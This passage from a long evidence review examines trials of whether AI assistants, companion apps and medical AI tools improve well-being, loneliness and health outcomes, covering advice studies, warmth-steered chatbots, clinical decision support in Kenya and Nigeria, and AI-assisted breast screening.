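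In eight of the versions, participants discussed their problem. These eight covered every combination of three features, each switched on or off: instructions that stressed safety, instructions to give specific and practical advice, and access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Participants answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation and straight after it, and about 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later.

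Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. An AI grader judged the stakes by how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People with very severe problems followed the advice least often, at a rate of 62%.

These figures are less alarming than they sound because participants judged for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully say yes if GPT-4o had suggested it. Very few people received advice in the highest-stakes category, so the trial is poor evidence about decisions such as divorcing or selling a house. But it does suggest that people don't become much more cautious about following advice as the stakes rise from low to moderately high.

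The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, as might be expected after 20 minutes discussing something like a failing relationship. By the follow-up, the gap had closed. The two groups were 0.02 apart on a combined score from ten questionnaires, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better for the advice group. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

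In every version of the conversation, about 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety. Discussing a problem with the AI did not detectably change that share.

Three-quarters of participants acted on the advice, and they improved more than those who didn't. This would have looked like a success without the hobby group, where people who followed a suggestion, perhaps to join a choir or buy better running shoes, improved by at least as much. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better soon afterwards, whatever the advice is.

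The two kinds of conversation are unlikely to have done people equal and lasting good, because well-being in both groups had returned to roughly where it started by the follow-up. Only a third group that had no conversation could rule out that possibility.

Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal details made a small difference. The share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. Well-being was still no higher than in the hobby group, so the details probably offset some of the negative effect of dwelling on a problem without adding any further benefit. Commercial assistants can draw on months of earlier conversations, far more than a questionnaire provides, so their personalisation may have larger effects.

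The researchers also had a second AI system check each reply and replace any that looked harmful, so the result applies to filtered advice. After reviewing the blocked replies, they judged that 0.09% of what GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply without this check.

The trial tested only a single session with GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old at the time and is far less capable than current models. Researchers also paid the participants to discuss a problem that day, whereas ordinary users tend to ask when they need an answer. A tenant who learns from an assistant that her eviction notice is invalid may keep her home. If one participant in a thousand had a conversation like that, the benefit would not show up in an average of ten questionnaires. The trial gives good reason to doubt that one ordinary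 conversation about a personal problem lastingly improves most people's mood, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI advice is useful.

### A month with a warm or a reserved AI

Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when talking to an AI becomes a habit. Participants talked to one for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got one of five versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that outsiders can download and modify. The versions differed in how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user.

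Kirk and colleagues controlled a language model's warmth by changing its internal calculations, because users can often override its written instructions through conversation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in many layers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm, personal reply with a formal, reserved one, and used them to calculate another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one of the layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved replies more likely. The researchers created five levels of warmth by adding all or half of the vector, leaving it out, or subtracting half or all of it.

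If a user says she is nervous about a job interview, a strongly warm version of the AI might say it gets nervous too and can't wait to hear how it goes, while a strongly reserved version might list three ways to prepare. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics like this one, and the other half debated government policy.

The researchers wanted to separate liking from wanting. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that she will barely enjoy. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting by asking participants each week to rate how sad they were that the conversations had finished, and at the end how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

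At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the reserved ones. Yet their desire for the warm versions grew relative to the reserved ones. Sadness at the end of the week averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and this gap widened over the month. People who had talked to a warm version also became more inclined to seek AI companionship, even though they felt less understood by the AI than before.

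People liked and wanted the moderately warm version most, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that models had become warmer over time. The typical 2025 model fell about halfway between the unmodified Llama and the moderately warm version.

Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. Roughly 25% of people given a warm version showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those given a reserved one, or about one extra case for every 23 people. Among those who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

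"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. About a fifth of people showed it even with a reserved AI, and some of them may have done so only because weekly ratings fluctuate. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. Still, participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the warmth probably caused the extra cases among users of the warm versions.

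Growing attachment to an AI is not bad in itself. Friends also become less exciting and harder to part with, and people are usually better off for having them. But after a month, people with a warm AI had the same emotional health as people with a reserved one, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, and their social health was not detectably different. Right after a conversation, the warm AIs improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the reserved ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month.

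People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended it with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, at the start of the month. The emotional group fared no differently from them, and the policy group fared slightly better. Debating policy may be more stimulating than going over one's worries every day. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the studies, so this comparison is less reliable than the others, but it points more to a missed benefit than to direct harm.

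### Two weeks without AI

In both of these trials, people had conversations with AI that they might not otherwise have had. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. Their 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and about 84% used it mainly for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared with the researchers were about relationships or personal reflection.

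A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. The second group had a one-day block, rather than none, to reduce the risk that its members would guess what the researchers expected, or that people would drop out of the two groups at very different rates.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the other group, with a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Mood, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

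Giving up AI for two weeks didn't make people noticeably less happy, which suggests that everyday use hadn't been making them much happier. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller drop in mood. They also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who value it most.

Zhao and colleagues explain the fall in loneliness by displacement: AI replaces contact with other people even when they don't use it for company. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a shoulder of lamb gets his answer faster than he would by phoning his mother, but he misses the conversation they would have had.

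Several findings support this explanation. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. People who socialised more after one week, or enjoyed it more, tended to be less lonely at the end. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses described asking people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues.

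Other findings fit less well with the idea that AI displaces human contact. If it did, those who use it most each day should gain most from giving it up, but daily use made no difference. The gains did vary with how long someone had had an account, perhaps because long-term users had stopped asking other people for help. Also, 42% of the responses reported little or no change in social life.

At the follow-up two weeks later, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, which is also puzzling because ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the two groups by then. Perhaps people had got back into the habit of calling their families. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and those who did may have differed between the groups. Even during the experiment, dropout was uneven, with 86% of the two-week group reaching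 the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The main result remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

A simpler possible explanation is that people who agree to give something up for two weeks, and are paid $80 if they succeed, make a special effort to fill the time well. Displacement is still the best-supported explanation, because participants did have more contact with other people, but the novelty of the experiment may have caused some of that contact.

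### What companion apps do for lonely people

Replika is advertised as "here to make you feel HEARD", and there is some evidence that AI companions can do this. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after chatting with the AI, and by almost exactly as much after chatting with a person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. Further experiments suggested that the companion helped mainly by making people feel heard, and that its conversational skill mattered less.

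The groups were small, with 54 people in the AI group and 46 in the human group. The human was a stranger, another online worker who had signed up for the same paid study. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on these apps, points out that human company may have benefits an AI lacks, such as an introduction to a wider circle of people. A stranger in a 15-minute text chat probably won't provide those benefits, so this comparison was a fairly easy test for the AI.

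De Freitas and colleagues then ran a longer experiment, in which one group talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The control group had no sessions and reported how lonely they were once a day. Each session reduced loneliness by about 6 points on average, and on most days the companion group was less lonely after a session than the control group was.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, though. The companion's users averaged 36.6 points for loneliness before their sessions. The control group averaged between 33 and 37 points on the three days reported in the paper's main text, so the users arrived at their sessions about as lonely as people who had no companion. Loneliness fell over the week at a similar rate in both groups, so although the companion helped repeatedly, there is little sign that its effects built up.

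*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The first version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, but a later revision reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

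People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But the longer use may not have caused this, because a bad month could lead someone both to chat more and to see less of their friends. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

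Heavy emotional use is also unusual. In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found no sign of emotional engagement in most of them. Even among the heaviest users of voice conversations, only a small group often talked to ChatGPT in an emotional way, so averages over all users reveal little about this group. Its members were more likely to say that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

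### A year of companionship

Researchers have not run a year-long randomised trial of AI companions, but two studies followed people for about that long. The first, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults. They lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four times over the year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

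When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more loneliness afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise caution. It seems fairly safe to conclude that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but much less certain that chatbots then deepen the loneliness.

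The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the follow-up, so people can drift into a relationship with a chatbot they first tried for fun.

People who were one standard deviation more involved with the chatbots at the end of the year spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation less time with others had well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Both links are weak, and multiplying them gives a tiny reduction in well-being, about 0.025 standard deviations, through less time with others.

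Even that figure may not reflect an effect of the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with final well-being. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and start spending evenings with a chatbot, which would produce the same numbers. Also, 63% of the original participants never returned, and those who did had been less happy at the start than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

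### Why the short and long studies disagree

| Study | Length | Comparison | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | YouTube, doing nothing or a stranger | As much relief from loneliness as with a stranger |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes, with a follow-up 2–3 weeks later | A chat with the AI about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | A reserved AI | No difference in emotional or social health |
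| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | One day without AI | Less loneliness without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | One year | None assigned | More use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | One year | None assigned | More involvement went with slightly lower well-being |

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked at different times. Those who asked a few minutes after a conversation found relief, while those who asked weeks later found none. These findings are compatible, because a conversation can make an evening less lonely without changing why the person's evenings are lonely. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports a similar contrast between immediate comfort and possible later harm.

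The results also depend on what AI is compared with. An AI companion helped more than being alone and about as much as talking to a stranger. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues compared AI with whatever people would otherwise do, which for some meant talking to a colleague or a sister. An assistant can easily be better than no help but worse than talking to someone close. Much the same applies to the therapy chatbots, which were mostly compared with a waiting list.

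The effects of companions are hardest to judge for people who are already isolated. Displacing human contact should harm them least, since a housebound widower who talks to a companion at night probably isn't missing a call from anyone. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions have lower well-being. They may have been unhappier beforehand, or the companion may make their isolation just bearable enough that they don't try to meet people.

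None of these experiments compared isolated people given an AI companion for several months with similar people given none. An even better trial would also test human contact that a charity could afford. De Freitas and colleagues mention a programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, which reduced loneliness within four weeks.

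## Does AI prevent avoidable harm in medicine?

Much of the avoidable suffering in medicine comes from mistakes and delays. A radiologist overlooks a tumour, a man takes his heart attack for indigestion, or a child gets an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics can't treat. AI might prevent some of this harm when patients ask an assistant about their symptoms, clinicians have a language model check their decisions, or specialised systems help read scans.

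### When patients describe their own symptoms

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. The chatbot's answer may determine whether these people see a doctor.

In a trial led by the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues tested whether assistants help with that decision. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

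*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers gave medical scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right level of care only about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the control group at either task.

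The conversations show how participants missed the right conditions. In a sample of 30, just over half began with a message that left out part of the scenario. Often working from incomplete descriptions, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. They suggested a little over two conditions per conversation on average, of which about a third were right, and participants had no good way of telling which. Many left the right condition out of their final answer even when a model had suggested it.

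The participants were pretending to be ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models also date from 2024, but Hua and colleagues show that a newer one can lose information in much the same way. In July 2026 they told ChatGPT, in a short message without punctuation, that they were throwing up and it might be food poisoning. ChatGPT suggested sips of water, rest and bland food, then listed some warning signs, and only at the end asked four questions, including one about existing medical conditions.

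Suppose the person has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment. ChatGPT may well tell her to go to hospital if she reads to the end and answers its questions, but if she feels too ill to read past the advice about toast and bananas, she may go to bed instead.

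Doctors normally ask questions before they give advice, and their advice depends heavily on the answers. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited by Hua and colleagues, doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 cases.

Hua and colleagues also tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented cases. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. None did so after the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, but the models still didn't always ask the right ones. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none before the instruction was added.

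The models did better when danger was obvious. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. When a patient mentioned a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, the models corrected it in eight of nine conversations, even without the extra instruction. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often real patients get bad advice, but they suggest that the risk is greatest when a serious illness sounds like a minor one.

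### How often the answers are unsafe

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 common health questions in late 2024. Doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, meaning worse than a qualified specialist would write. Gemini and GPT-4o fell in between. The doctors rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama.

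Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. Another told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast. The most common fault was not asking about the patient. For example, when asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, GPT-4o assumed the object was a penny, but a parent could mistake a button battery for one, and a battery would need urgent removal.

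Only one doctor graded the answers to each question, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time because they can see the patient or the medical record, but nobody knows the actual rate.

Chatbots still give some unsafe answers. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) covers 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Reviewers rated 28 of the answers (9.3%) unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them seriously so. The rate ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, although differences of this size could be due to chance. The earlier study used different questions and graders, so comparing the two doesn't show whether chatbots have become safer.

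OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of the tool. Researchers wrote 60 cases and produced 960 conversations from them by varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was.

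ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care, according to *CARE-Bench*. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it noted early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. When friends or family played down the symptoms in a borderline case, it became much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care. OpenAI has said that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people have to decide whether to go to hospital before a doctor there can diagnose or treat them.

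The test may have made the tool look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a follow-up with five other leading models. In some trials the model had to pick one of four lettered options, and in others it could reply freely to a patient's message. The researchers conclude that the format accounts for part of the failure rate, though they couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. Real users don't ask for multiple-choice answers, but they also don't describe their illness completely and in order, so a test with well-written cases can also make a model look better than it is.

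### Good advice that changes nothing

Patients still have to act on correct advice, and with diet that means several times a day for months. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), Li, Balloccu and colleagues added two language models to a scripted chatbot that comments on people's food diaries. One reworded the scripted messages, and the other offered counselling about problems such as eating under stress. Twenty people compared pairs of messages and preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time.

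Li and colleagues then ran a seven-week randomised trial with 81 people. One group had the scripted chatbot, one had the reworded messages, and one had rewording and counselling. The language models had little or no effect on diet, mood or how much people used the chatbot. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, which is about the number expected by chance.

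The trial shows that people can prefer the way a chatbot writes without eating any differently. Everyone had a chatbot and kept a food diary, so there was no comparison to show whether the chatbot as a whole helped. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the language models were small even for 2024.

Other trials of health coaching have been more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and found the most consistent benefits in the 22 trials of chatbots and other interactive programs, especially for managing chronic illness. However, the review counted favourable results without estimating an average effect, and only 12 of the trials compared AI with similar help from a person.

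### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and may treat a feverish baby, a sprained ankle and high blood pressure in the same morning. Since 2025 some of these officers have used AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as they fill it in. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to read. A red alert, triggered for instance by an unnecessary antibiotic prescription, opens a window that the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes the final decision.

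*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool, which Penda Health had given to a random half of the officers in each clinic. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

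Penda also had to get officers to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, officers left many red alerts unresolved, so Penda coached them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were also triggering fewer red alerts to begin with, which suggests they had learned from it.

The effect on patients was less clear. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those treated with AI support said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

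A later trial, led from a Kenyan research institute, used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

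Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

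The notes improved again, and reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI support. They found no serious harm attributable to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a mistake. For example, prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold counts as an error, but the patient still recovers. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits without AI. Only 4.3% of patients in that group later said they were not feeling better.

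The errors that do matter may take longer than two weeks to show. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer examining an infant heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said AI Consult helped her catch something she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medication. A diagnosis like this could change the child's life without affecting a 14-day count of treatment failures. Deaths and hospital stays would be better measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

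Clinicians also have to act on a warning for it to prevent harm. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in fewer than 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) examined a less obvious problem with judging care from written notes. Community health workers in Nigeria saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, and afterwards assessed the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

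The health workers said the AI feedback helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. With the feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

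For 59 of the patients, more highly trained academic doctors also compared the plans, using only the written records. They thought the AI had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met these 59 patients put the reduction at about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The AI may have mainly made the notes more complete and consistent, which impresses someone who sees only the notes. If a health worker fails to notice that a patient is short of breath, the language model can't take it into account, and a later reader may not realise that anything is missing. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, the improvement in its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

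The academic doctors may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had suggested more treatment. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have known better which patients would keep taking their tablets. Only the patients' later health could show which group was right, and the study could not measure the AI's effect on it because the researchers never let the AI influence treatment.

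The health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's.

### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from image-analysis software rather than chatbots. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored the images for cancer risk, then one radiologist examined the low-risk images and two examined the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

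This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. They also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, with a similar rate of false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has one removed goes through surgery she didn't need.

The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI was appreciably worse than two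 radiologists, and found that it was not.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, so finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment, while others might never have caused harm. Comparing breast cancer deaths with and without AI screening would help show how many belong in each group, but that will take many more years of follow-up.

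It is much more certain that AI saves radiologists' time, which could also reduce suffering. A hospital with too few radiologists could use the time saved to shorten the wait for women who have found a lump.

### Who catches the mistakes

| Use | Who checks the AI | When a mistake comes to light | Closest measure of health so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients asking an assistant | Usually only the patient | When the patient gets worse, if anyone makes the connection | Diet and mood in a small trial; most tests use invented cases |
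| Clinicians using a language model | The clinician, who can examine the patient | At a follow-up visit, or never if the patient goes elsewhere | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| AI in breast screening | At least one radiologist | Often within about two years, as an interval cancer | Interval cancers |

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice have the least protection from its mistakes, because they have to spot them without already knowing the answer. Mistakes may also go unrecorded. If a man dies at home after a chatbot tells him his chest pain is probably heartburn, his family may never look at the conversation. Draelos and colleagues suspect that such harm is under-reported for this reason.

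A clinician can check the AI's advice against the patient's condition, but the Nigerian results show that this does not guarantee good choices. Busy clinicians may also come to accept the advice without much thought. Errors are easier to find in breast screening, because the programme calls women back on a fixed schedule and can trace many of the cancers it missed. A hospital that introduces the software can find out within a few years whether it is missing more cancers than before.

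Reports of success often mix these kinds of evidence. Ceccarelli and colleagues classed 40 of their 54 trials (74%) as positive, but they counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, alongside symptoms and deaths. A trial in which AI helped doctors find more bowel polyps would count as a clinical success even if no patient lived longer or felt better. The 74% therefore doesn't measure the share of trials in which AI made people healthier.

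### Where the alternative is no doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. An assistant that is worse than a doctor could still do a lot of good for someone who can't reach one, if it is better than a search engine, a neighbour's advice or a guess.

In a British trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used AI assistants did no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Someone with little schooling and no reliable internet search might gain more from an assistant, or might find it even harder to describe symptoms in a way the assistant can use. None of the trials cited here gave assistants to people without access to a doctor and then measured their health.

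Many people in poorer countries see a health worker who has limited training and no senior colleague to ask. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of people in low- and middle-income countries who die of treatable conditions had already reached the health system. For these patients, better decisions in the clinic could matter more than a chatbot on their phone. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians rated health workers' answers to patients as safer when the workers had help from a GPT model, though the clinicians often disagreed about what was safe. They were again rating written answers, the kind of evidence that looked too optimistic in Kano.

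AI Consult's language model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of building the system and training staff, but they suggest that even a small health benefit could be worth paying for. Penda was already well run, with electronic records and regular audits, so a weaker clinic might gain more. But in the Nigerian study, the health workers' plans had plenty of room for improvement and the AI still made little difference.

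Advice also has to suit what the patient can do. A woman in London with a fever and a stiff neck only needs to be told to go to the emergency department. A woman with the same symptoms who lives a day's journey from the nearest hospital also needs to know what to do on the way and what a local clinic could give her first. Unnecessary alarms cost her more too, since a wasted trip may use up money her family set aside for food.

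## Can AI reduce suffering on a larger scale, through science, services and safety?

AI can help people who never use an assistant, such as a farmer who sows at the right time because of a good forecast or a pedestrian whom a driverless car avoids hitting. One drug or forecast can reach millions of people, so these benefits could far exceed those from conversations with AI. They also depend on the work of many other people and organisations.

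### The optimistic case

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei describes in detail how large AI's benefits could be. He runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so he has a commercial interest in the question, though he also writes a good deal about AI's dangers. The essay assumes that developers will build a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. This system could work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and its owners could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei then considers what would happen over the following five to ten years.

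Amodei's boldest claims concern biology. He estimates that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. He argues that these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent is what limits such discoveries, millions of talented AI systems might make them at least ten times faster. Medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring cures for most mental illness and the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease.

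He accepts that intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells grow at their own speed, and a clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A very effective drug gets through faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. He is less confident about poverty, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

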